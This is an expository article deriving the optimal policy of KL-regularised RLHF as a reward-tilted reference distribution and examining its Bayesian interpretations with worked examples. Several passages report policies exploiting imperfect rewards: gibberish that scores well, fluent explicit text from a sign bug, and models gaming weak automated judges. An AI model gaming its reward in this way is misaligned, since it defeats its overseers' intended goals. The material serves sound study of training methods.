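# KL-Regularised Reward Maximisation as Bayesian Inference: Tilted Distributions, the Partition Function and the Identifiability of Rewards

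## What does KL-regularised reward maximisation ask a model to do?

KL-regularised reward maximisation trains a probabilistic model to produce outputs that score well on a numerical measure, while keeping the model close to an existing one. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods behind the first ChatGPT and its successors. "KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a penalty on this divergence, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

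### Policies and rewards

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and a response y made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the model supplies the probability of each token given everything before it, and the probability of the whole response is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

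These products get small quickly. If every token in a 100-token response had a probability of one half, the whole response would have a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. This is one reason nearly everything below uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the entire response as the action. The fit is a little loose because in some other problems, such as controlling a robot, each action changes the next situation and rewards may arrive at every step. In the standard language-model setting, an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score.

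The score is the reward, r(x,y), a single number for response y to prompt x. It can come from a program that checks the answer to a sum, but in RLHF it comes from a second model fitted to human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset of such judgements. Someone asked two models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. A reward function consistent with this preference gives the second answer a higher number, but the example alone doesn't determine how much higher.

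Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a model is trained only to maximise average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. A model trained to this optimum would answer every request for a poem about the sea with the same poem. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

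Learned rewards are also imperfect, so a policy can learn to produce odd text that scores well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue passages from novels, with a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the continuations became strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

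### KL divergence and its direction

The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The charge depends on the KL divergence:

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

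Suppose that a prompt allows only two responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Then

KL(π || π_ref) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

KL(π_ref || π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

KL divergence isn't a distance in the strict sense, because the order of its two arguments matters. If the reference gives B a probability of one half and the policy drops B altogether, KL(π || π_ref) is only ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while KL(π_ref || π) is infinite. If the reference instead gives B one chance in a thousand and the policy raises it to one half, KL(π || π_ref) is 2.76 nats, while KL(π_ref || π) is 0.69. The RLHF penalty uses KL(π || π_ref), so it is large when the policy favours responses that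 were rare under the reference, and fairly small when the policy drops responses that were common.

(The names for the two directions are a trap. Lambert follows the commoner usage and calls KL(π || π_ref) the reverse KL, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call the same formula the forward KL. It is safer to look at which distribution comes first.)

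Recent experiments show a benefit and a drawback of that leniency. In the mathematical-reasoning tests of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a penalty on KL(π || π_ref) worked better than one on KL(π_ref || π), probably because the latter kept the policy more random than the task needed. But in the experiments of *ARMOR* (2026), strengthening the penalty on KL(π || π_ref) reduced that divergence drastically, while KL(π_ref || π) fell much more slowly. A policy can have a small KL(π || π_ref) and still have lost a good part of what the reference could produce.

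### The objective

Putting the reward and the penalty together gives the quantity that training tries to maximise, for each prompt and then on average over prompts:

E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

E_π[r(x,y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. The positive number β, the temperature, is the weight on the penalty. An equivalent way to write the objective is to give each sampled response the adjusted score

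r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and maximise the average of that. A response that the policy has made e times likelier than it was under the reference (about 2.7 times) loses β points of reward. A response that has become less likely gains a bonus. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats β as the price of moving away from the reference, and the price is in units of reward per nat.

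The two-response example shows the effect of the temperature. Response A now earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the reference still gives each a probability of 0.5. The table gives the objective's value for four policies at three temperatures.

| Policy's probability of A | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
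| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.692 | 0.618 | −0.123 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.863 | 0.532 | −2.781 |
| 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0.307 | −5.931 |

When β is small, drift is cheap and the best of these four policies always answers A. When β is large, hardly any gain in reward is worth the cost, and the best of the four is the reference itself. At β = 1 the policy should lean towards A without giving up B. (The exact optimum falls between the rows; it is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).)

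The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both doesn't change the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference. They then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. On other tasks they set a target KL divergence instead, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, and raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare.

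Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them in the range where the learned reward is still valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. A bug in the same project illustrates the third reason. It flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was still pulled towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model therefore learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

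The second reason, staying where the reward is valid, has weaker support. In one experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters against a weak automated judge, using either no penalty or penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, every resulting policy had learned to exploit the weak one to a similar degree. A large enough β would have prevented this, since the policy doesn't move in the limit of large β, but it would also have prevented the improvement that the training was meant to produce.

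### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual pipeline starts with a reference model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. People then compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores.

Comparisons replaced ratings for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for marks from 1 to 10, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and marks drifted as the model's outputs changed. Choosing the best of several responses was easier to do consistently, but labellers still often disagreed. Given four options, pairs of labellers picked the same one 38% of the time for cheerful text and 46% for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. A model of such data has to allow for disagreement between labellers, and perhaps for inconsistency in each labeller's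 own choices.

The Bradley–Terry model does this by making the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.731, and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. Zeng and colleagues explain how the formula can arise when a person perceives each response's reward with some random error added and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is a convenient assumption about how people choose, and their real errors may not follow this distribution.

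Fitting the reward model then amounts to logistic regression. For each comparison, with y_w the response that the person preferred and y_l the other, the loss is

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a distribution over tokens. If it scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.313. If it scores the preferred response 1 lower, the loss is 1.313, and training raises that response's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave it unchanged.

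In the last step, the policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, the training program subtracts the penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with high adjusted scores more likely. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. This step uses reinforcement learning because a response is a string of discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient methods can't differentiate through the choice of tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that avoids this problem by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

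The training recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT became the template around the time of ChatGPT's release. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Later recipes have many more stages, and much of their reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

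The penalty is older than these systems and was first used outside chat. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied the idea to neural sequence models under the name "conservative fine-tuning". They trained a network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. The share of notes in excessively repetitive passages fell from 63% to almost nothing. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to conversation, with rewards based on signs such as the sentiment of a person's replies. They also separated the penalty into a term that favours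 words that are likely under the prior and a term that favours variety. Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from human comparisons. People preferred the continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original's 86% of the time. The model had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but the same objective is used today.

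That objective raises three questions. What policy maximises it? Are Korbak and colleagues right to call that policy a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a prior belief on evidence, and if so, what is the belief about? How much can anyone know about the reward behind people's choices when people report only which of two responses they prefer?

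## Why is the optimal policy the reference distribution reweighted by exponentiated reward?

A few lines of algebra give the policy that maximises the objective and show exactly how far every other policy falls short. The objective is an average over prompts, and if the policy is unrestricted, its behaviour on one prompt doesn't limit its behaviour on another. We can therefore find the best policy by maximising the objective on each prompt separately, as Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. Generating responses token by token doesn't restrict the policy, because a product of next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over complete responses.

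### The derivation

Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they would merge if the reward were also a logarithm. It can be written as one, since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β). Substituting this gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The trouble is that the expression under π(y) isn't a probability distribution, because its values add up to

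Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

and Z, the partition function, is usually not 1. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now put Z π*(y) in place of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, and since the probabilities π(y) sum to 1, the result is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. (This follows from averaging the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, with z = π*(y)/π(y), over responses drawn from π. Equality holds only at z = 1.) So the objective's maximum is β log Z, and only π* attains it. For any other policy π, the objective is lower by exactly β KL(π || π*), which depends on the divergence from the optimum. The penalty in the objective uses the divergence from the reference instead.

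*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) and *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) both prove the identity in this form. It makes J(π) an affine function of KL(π || π*), with slope −β and intercept β log Z. In their main text, Korbak and colleagues write that J(π) is proportional to −KL(π || π*), which isn't quite right, though their appendix does mention the constant. Proportionality would make the best attainable value zero for every prompt, when it is β log Z, which varies from prompt to prompt. Their conclusion that maximising J and minimising KL(π || π*) are the same problem still holds, because Z doesn't depend on the policy.

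Maximising KL-regularised reward and minimising KL(π || π*) remain the same problem when the policy can't match π*. A real network uses one limited set of weights for all prompts, so the best it can do is minimise its average KL(π || π*) over prompts. Cohen and colleagues study an extreme case, in which the only permitted change to a model is adding one fixed vector to its logits (the scores that it turns into token probabilities) at every step. The ideal correction usually depends on the prompt and the text so far, so a fixed vector can reproduce π* only in special cases. The optimum may also not be unique, since two policies in a restricted set can be equally close to π*.

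The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL penalty, and a different penalty would give a different optimum. Moitra and colleagues compare KL with a Wasserstein distance, which increases with how far probability has to move. Their base distribution has two equal humps, centred at −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. The KL penalty leaves the humps roughly where they are and makes the one at 2 heavier. The Wasserstein penalty moves every sample towards 2, so a sample at −2 ends up at 0. The KL-regularised optimum is a reweighting because KL depends only on how probable each response is, not on how similar the responses are to one another.

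### The older result

Mathematicians and physicists knew this result long before anyone applied it to language models. For a distribution Q and a function f, the Gibbs variational principle is

log E_Q[exp(f)] = max_P { E_P[f] − KL(P || Q) }

Setting Q = π_ref and f = r/β and multiplying by β turns the left side into β log Z. The principle is standard, and Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory From Coding to Learning* (2025) applies it to a problem in learning theory, where a randomised predictor should make few errors on its training data while staying close to a fixed reference distribution. The solution again multiplies the reference by an exponential, here of minus the error. In physics, the same formula describes a system at a given temperature, with energy in place of −r, which is where β gets its name.

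The Donsker–Varadhan formula is the companion result. It holds P fixed and varies the function:

KL(P || Q) = sup_f { E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp(f)] }

Rodríguez Gálvez calls the two results two sides of the same coin, since each follows from the other by convex duality. The course notes *Variational Characterizations* point out a practical use: the formula bounds an average under a difficult distribution by quantities that involve an easier one. For a policy, the bound is

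E_π[r] ≤ β KL(π || π_ref) + β log Z

It holds for every positive β, and it limits how much reward a policy can earn at a given distance from the reference.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the less likely responses have higher rewards.

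At β = 1, the exponentiated rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, which add up to Z = 1.749. Dividing by Z gives

π* = 0.400, 0.389, 0.211

The average reward rises from 0.350 under the reference to 0.811 under the optimal policy, at a KL divergence of 0.252 nats. The objective is therefore 0.811 − 0.252 = 0.559, which matches the log of the partition function, log 1.749.

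At β = 0.5, the exponents double. The weights are 0.700, 1.847 and 2.730, Z is 5.277, and

π* = 0.133, 0.350, 0.517

The average reward is now 1.385 and the divergence is 1.106 nats. The objective is 1.385 − 0.5 × 1.106 = 0.832, which is 0.5 log 5.277.

The table scores four policies at both temperatures. Each loss is the gap between the policy's objective and the best attainable one.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL from reference | J at β = 1 | Loss at β = 1 | J at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 0.5 |
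|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.209 | 0.350 | 0.482 |
| Optimum for β = 1 (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.685 | 0.147 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 1.385 | 1.106 | 0.279 | 0.280 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 2.000 | 2.996 | −0.996 | 1.555 | 0.502 | 0.330 |

To check the identity on the first row, compute the reference's divergence from the optimum at β = 1:

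KL(π_ref || π*) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.400) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.389) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.211) = 0.391 − 0.110 − 0.072 = 0.209

This is the loss in the table. For the policy that always answers C, the divergence is −ln 0.211, or 1.555, which also matches the table.

At β = 1 the worst response is still the likeliest one, even though this policy is exactly optimal. The reason is clear from the ratio of two responses' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

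π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β]

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), starting from its odds under the reference. A starts 2.8 times as likely as B, and B's reward is one point higher, which at β = 1 multiplies its odds relative to A by only 2.718. B overtakes A when β falls below 0.971, and C overtakes B when β falls below 0.621. A can therefore remain the trained policy's most likely answer even when training has succeeded and the reward favours B over A.

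### What an error in the reward costs

In practice, training optimises the policy for an estimate r̂ of the reward. If it finds the exact optimum π̂, the loss under the true reward is β KL(π̂ || π*). Kang uses this formula to separate two things a reward model might get right. Suppose the model doubles every reward in the example, to 0, 2 and 4. It still ranks the responses perfectly, but the scale is wrong. At β = 1, its tilted policy (the table's third row) loses 0.280 under the true rewards, more than the 0.209 lost by the untrained reference.

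Getting the best response right is easier than getting the whole distribution right. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from taking the top-ranked response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Earlier bounds on the loss in the regularised objective fall only in inverse proportion to that number. Kang's conditions include a fixed minimum gap between the best response and every other, which is a strong assumption because two answers to a prompt may differ only in punctuation.

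The formula also shows how errors on rare responses can do great damage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that nearly always gives a good output but gives a bad one with small probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad one, but an automated judge gives the bad one a positive score γ. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the judge's mean squared error on the model's own outputs is only 0.04. At β = 0.2, however, the policy optimised for this judge produces a bad output 60% of the time, because the tilt multiplies the probability of the responses that the judge overrates. The policy's loss is 1.02, slightly more than the difference in true reward between a good output and a bad one.

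### When the identity holds

The derivation divides by Z, so Z must be finite, and Moitra and colleagues state this as the condition for a unique optimum. A language model with a limit on response length meets this condition if its rewards are finite, because there are finitely many possible token sequences. If response length is unlimited and rewards are unbounded, Z can be infinite, in which case the tilted distribution is undefined.

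If π_ref(y) is zero, π*(y) is also zero whatever the reward, because a policy that gave y any probability would incur an infinite penalty. A finite reward also can't reduce a positive probability to zero. Kang shows that if every reward lies between −M and M, the tilt changes each response's probability by a factor between e^(−2M/β) and e^(2M/β). Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example puts them between −1 and 1 without changing π*, so at β = 1 no response could become more than 7.4 times as likely, and C becomes 4.2 times as likely.

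Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, since the softmax function that produces their token probabilities never outputs zero, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but probabilities near zero are common. For the tilt to raise a response's probability from one in a billion to one half, its reward must exceed that of the typical alternative by about 20.7β. If rewards span two points, this is impossible at β = 1, but at β = 0.05 it takes an advantage of only about one point. Whether a rare response is effectively excluded therefore depends on the temperature β as much as on the reference distribution.

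### Very small and very large temperatures

As β shrinks towards zero, the differences in r/β grow without limit, and the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward response that has nonzero probability under the reference. In the example, the probability of C reaches 0.9998 at β = 0.1. The maximum value of the objective, β log Z, approaches the maximum reward, 2.

If several responses tie for the highest reward, then as β approaches zero they share all the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. If B also had a reward of 2, the limit would be 0.833 for B and 0.167 for C, the same five-to-one ratio as in the reference. When β is exactly zero, the penalty vanishes, so every way of dividing the probability between B and C is equally good and the optimum is no longer unique. The limit is the optimum with the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

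As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, so π* approaches the reference and the maximum value of the objective approaches the reference's average reward, 0.350. At β = 10, π* gives the three responses probabilities of 0.675, 0.266 and 0.059.

### A fixed KL budget

Instead of charging for divergence, a developer might set a limit: maximise the average reward subject to KL(π || π_ref) ≤ ε, where ε is now a budget in nats. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, derive the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for optimising under a constraint. When the limit binds, the optimum is again π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and β is the multiplier. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.)

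The identity gives a quick proof. Choose β so that π* uses exactly the budget ε. For any policy π within the budget, J(π) ≤ J(π*), which rearranges to

E_π[r] ≤ E_π*[r] + β [KL(π || π_ref) − ε]

The bracket is zero or negative, so π earns no more than π*.

The right β for a given divergence budget is easy to find because the divergence of π* from the reference never falls as β decreases. Phan and colleagues show this by differentiating the divergence with respect to 1/β, which gives the variance of the reward under π* divided by β, a quantity that can't be negative. In the example, a budget of 0.252 nats corresponds to β = 1 and one of 1.106 nats to β = 0.5. Half a nat corresponds to β ≈ 0.74 and allows an average reward of about 1.02. The Donsker–Varadhan bound confirms this maximum. For half a nat of divergence, it caps the average reward at 1.06 with β = 1 and at 1.02 with β = 0.74, which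 the tilted policy attains.

When the budget is above ln 20 (2.996 nats), the multiplier is zero and raising the budget further has no effect, because the policy can already answer C every time.

A budget for each prompt generally leads to a different β for each prompt, while a budget for the average divergence over all prompts leads to one shared β. Ziegler and colleagues were in effect searching for that shared multiplier when they adjusted β to hold their models at a target divergence. The multiplier also gives the rate at which the attainable reward increases with the budget. At β = 0.74, a slightly larger budget increases the reward by about 0.74 points per additional nat.

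## In what sense is the optimal policy a Bayesian posterior, and a posterior over what?

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after learning something. For a hypothesis h and an event e, the rule is

P(h|e) = P(h) P(e|h) / P(e)

The prior P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone learns of the event. The likelihood P(e|h) is the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true. The evidence P(e) is the probability of the event averaged over all the hypotheses, and P(h|e) is the posterior. In the tilted distribution a response y takes the place of the hypothesis, and the other terms match up like this (leaving out the prompt):

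| Bayesian term | Counterpart in KL-regularised training |
|---|---|
| Prior | π_ref(y) |
| Likelihood | exp(r(y)/β) |
| Evidence | Z |
| Posterior | π*(y) |
| Evidence lower bound | J(π)/β |

(The vocabulary varies. Korbak and colleagues call exp(r/β) the evidence, a name that statisticians usually keep for Z.)

The table has no entry for the event e. In ordinary Bayesian inference, somebody observes an event, such as a test result or a coin landing heads. Here a developer has written down or trained a reward function, and it isn't obvious what anyone has observed.

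### An event called "optimal"

One way to fill the gap is to invent an event. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a tutorial on this approach, which goes by the name of control as inference. He attaches to each action a binary variable O, where O = 1 means that the action was "optimal", and defines the probability of O = 1 as the exponential of the reward. Korbak and colleagues use one such variable for a whole response. With the temperature written out, the definition is

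P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

Conditioning the reference policy on O = 1 by Bayes' rule then gives π* exactly.

Since a probability can't exceed 1, the definition works only if no reward is above zero. In the three-response example from the previous section, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so at β = 1 the reward of 2 would give a "probability" of 7.389. Levine fixes this by subtracting the highest reward from all of them. The rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods become 0.135, 0.368 and 1.

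We can simulate this event by drawing 1,000 responses from the reference and accepting each with the probability just calculated. The draw gives about 700 As, 250 Bs and 50 Cs, of which 95 As, 92 Bs and 50 Cs are accepted on average. Of these 237 accepted responses, 40.0% are As, 38.9% are Bs and 21.1% are Cs, which matches the optimal policy for β = 1.

The shift doesn't change the posterior, because it multiplies every likelihood by e⁻² and dividing by Z removes that factor. Z itself falls from 1.749 to 0.237. Subtracting 10 from the original rewards would have worked equally well, but fewer than one response in 10,000 would then have counted as optimal. So the absolute probability of being "optimal" is arbitrary, and only the ratios between responses matter. If rewards have no upper limit, no shift can bring them all below zero. Levine points out that one can then treat exp(r/β) as a weight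 instead of a probability and drop the variable O. The posterior is the same, which suggests that O is mostly a notational convenience.

The division between prior and likelihood is also partly a convention. Levine starts from a uniform prior over actions and notes that any other prior can be folded into the reward. In the example, a uniform prior with rewards −0.357, −0.386 and −0.996 gives the same π* as the original reference with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

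### The evidence lower bound

The last row of the table follows from the identity in the previous section. Dividing it by β gives

J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π || π*)

If rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, the partition function Z equals the evidence, P(O = 1). J(π)/β is then at most the log evidence, with equality only when π = π*.

Statisticians use such bounds when they can't compute a posterior directly. They choose a family of manageable distributions and look for the member with the highest bound, a method called variational inference. Korbak and colleagues claim formally that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is an instance of this method, in which the network's possible settings define the family and training raises the bound. The claim is mathematically correct, up to the factor of β.

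Their verbal description of the evidence is less sound. In their 2022 paper, the evidence is the assumption that the language model is optimal under the reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), changed this to the assumption that the model is optimal at "trading off fitting the prior and maximizing reward". Neither version quite fits the equations, in which O depends on a single response. Conditioning on a model's optimality would require a likelihood for each possible model and a prior over models. The thesis wording also seems to count the prior twice, because it includes closeness to the prior in the evidence, whereas exp(r/β) contains only the reward.

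The appendix to the 2022 paper has an example that fits much better. Suppose the reward r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Most rewards aren't defined as the log probability of an event like this.

### Responses, trajectories and parameters

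The tilted distribution is a posterior over responses, and a distribution over responses is a single policy. The phrase "posterior over policies" can therefore mislead, because KL-regularised training does not produce a range of candidate policies with a degree of belief in each. The tilted distribution's probabilities are also not degrees of belief about which response is best. In the three-response example, C certainly has the highest reward, but at β = 1 the optimal policy chooses it only 21.1% of the time.

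Control as inference usually deals with a posterior over trajectories. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations an agent meets and actions it takes, where the environment determines what follows each action. Levine gives every step its own optimality variable and conditions on all of them being 1, which multiplies each trajectory's prior probability by the exponential of its total reward divided by β. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use this posterior for language-model agents that shop on a simulated website or carry out science experiments in a text-based world.

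For a model that only writes text, the environment does nothing except add each new token to the end. A trajectory is then just a response built up in steps, and the two posteriors coincide. Levine's method of computing the policy works backwards from the end of the trajectory. For each prefix (the text so far), it finds the probability that O = 1 if the reference policy writes the rest. The optimal probability of the next token is then

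π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × P(O = 1 | prefix and token) / P(O = 1 | prefix)

Bayes' rule also applies at each token. The soft value of a prefix is β log P(O = 1 | prefix), so the optimal policy favours tokens that lead to prefixes with a higher soft value.

The optimal policy is different from a posterior over parameters. A Bayesian who was unsure about a network's weights would start with a prior over the weights and update it to a posterior. PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, uses distributions over parameters called Gibbs posteriors, which have the same exponential form as the randomised predictor in the previous section.

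A small example shows that weighting whole policies by reward differs from tilting the distribution over responses. Suppose two candidate policies are equally plausible, one answering A 90% of the time and the other 10%, and both answering B otherwise. A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β = 1. Weighting each policy by the exponential of its average reward gives the first a probability of 0.69. Sampling a policy with these probabilities and then a response from it gives A 65% of the time, up from 50% before the update. If we instead take the 50–50 mixture of the two policies as the reference and tilt its distribution over responses, we get A 73% of the time.

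The KL-regularised objective in RLHF yields a posterior over responses, because its penalty compares two distributions over responses. When the environment is deterministic, the objective also yields a posterior over trajectories. A posterior over parameters would require a penalty on the KL divergence between two distributions over parameters, whereas RLHF training produces a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty about them.

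### Updating without an observation

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a way to keep the Bayesian form without inventing an event. Suppose a statistician wants to learn the median of a population but has no trustworthy model of how the data arise, and therefore no likelihood. She does have prior beliefs p(θ) about the median, and she can measure how badly a candidate value θ fits an observation d with a loss, such as l(θ,d) = |θ − d|. Bissiri and colleagues tell her to adopt the distribution q that minimises

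E_q[l(θ,d)] + KL(q || p)

The same algebra that gave π* gives q(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp(−l(θ,d)). If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The KL term follows from requiring coherence, which means that updating on one observation and then on another must give the same distribution as updating on both at once.

The information doesn't have to be a random event. One of their examples is an expert who declares that θ is close to 0. Nobody has a model of what else the expert might have said, so there is no sensible P(statement | θ). But we can easily write down a loss that grows as θ moves away from 0, such as wθ² with a positive weight w.

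A reward function can be used in the same way. Replacing θ with a response, p with the reference policy, and the loss with −r/β gives π* as the updated distribution. The rewards can be positive, as long as Z is finite. The coherence property still holds, so tilting the reference by a reward for accuracy and then tilting the result by a reward for brevity at the same β gives the same policy as tilting once by the sum of the two rewards.

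The two cases still differ, because q describes the statistician's beliefs about the population's true median, while a prompt such as "write a poem about the sea" has no true response to guess.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish a belief posterior, which describes what someone believes about an uncertain fact, from a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing at random among actions. They prove that a loss-based update is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. For example, the negative log-likelihood of n observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown spread σ is, up to a constant, their sum of squares divided by 2σ², plus n log σ. If we drop the n log σ, the loss always falls as σ grows, so the update shifts belief toward a larger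 spread whatever the data, which no likelihood can do.

Under their test, exp(−loss) is a genuine likelihood only if its sum over all possible data is the same for every hypothesis. The optimality variable O passes only because we also define P(O = 0 | y) as 1 − exp(r(y)/β), even though the outcome O = 0 plays no part in training. Any reward that is bounded above can be turned into a likelihood this way, so we learn very little about a reward from the fact that it passes.

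Bissiri and colleagues regard their update as a valid revision of beliefs even without a likelihood, but McAlinn and Takanashi disagree. McAlinn and Takanashi's view seems to fit language models better, because a policy is a rule for choosing at random among responses. On that view, π_ref is a default rule and needn't express a belief about anything.

### What fixes β

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability model fixes the scale of the log-likelihood, so there is no temperature to choose. If the reward were a log-likelihood, β would be 1. A loss has no natural scale, so someone must choose how much weight to give it relative to the prior, and this weight corresponds to 1/β.

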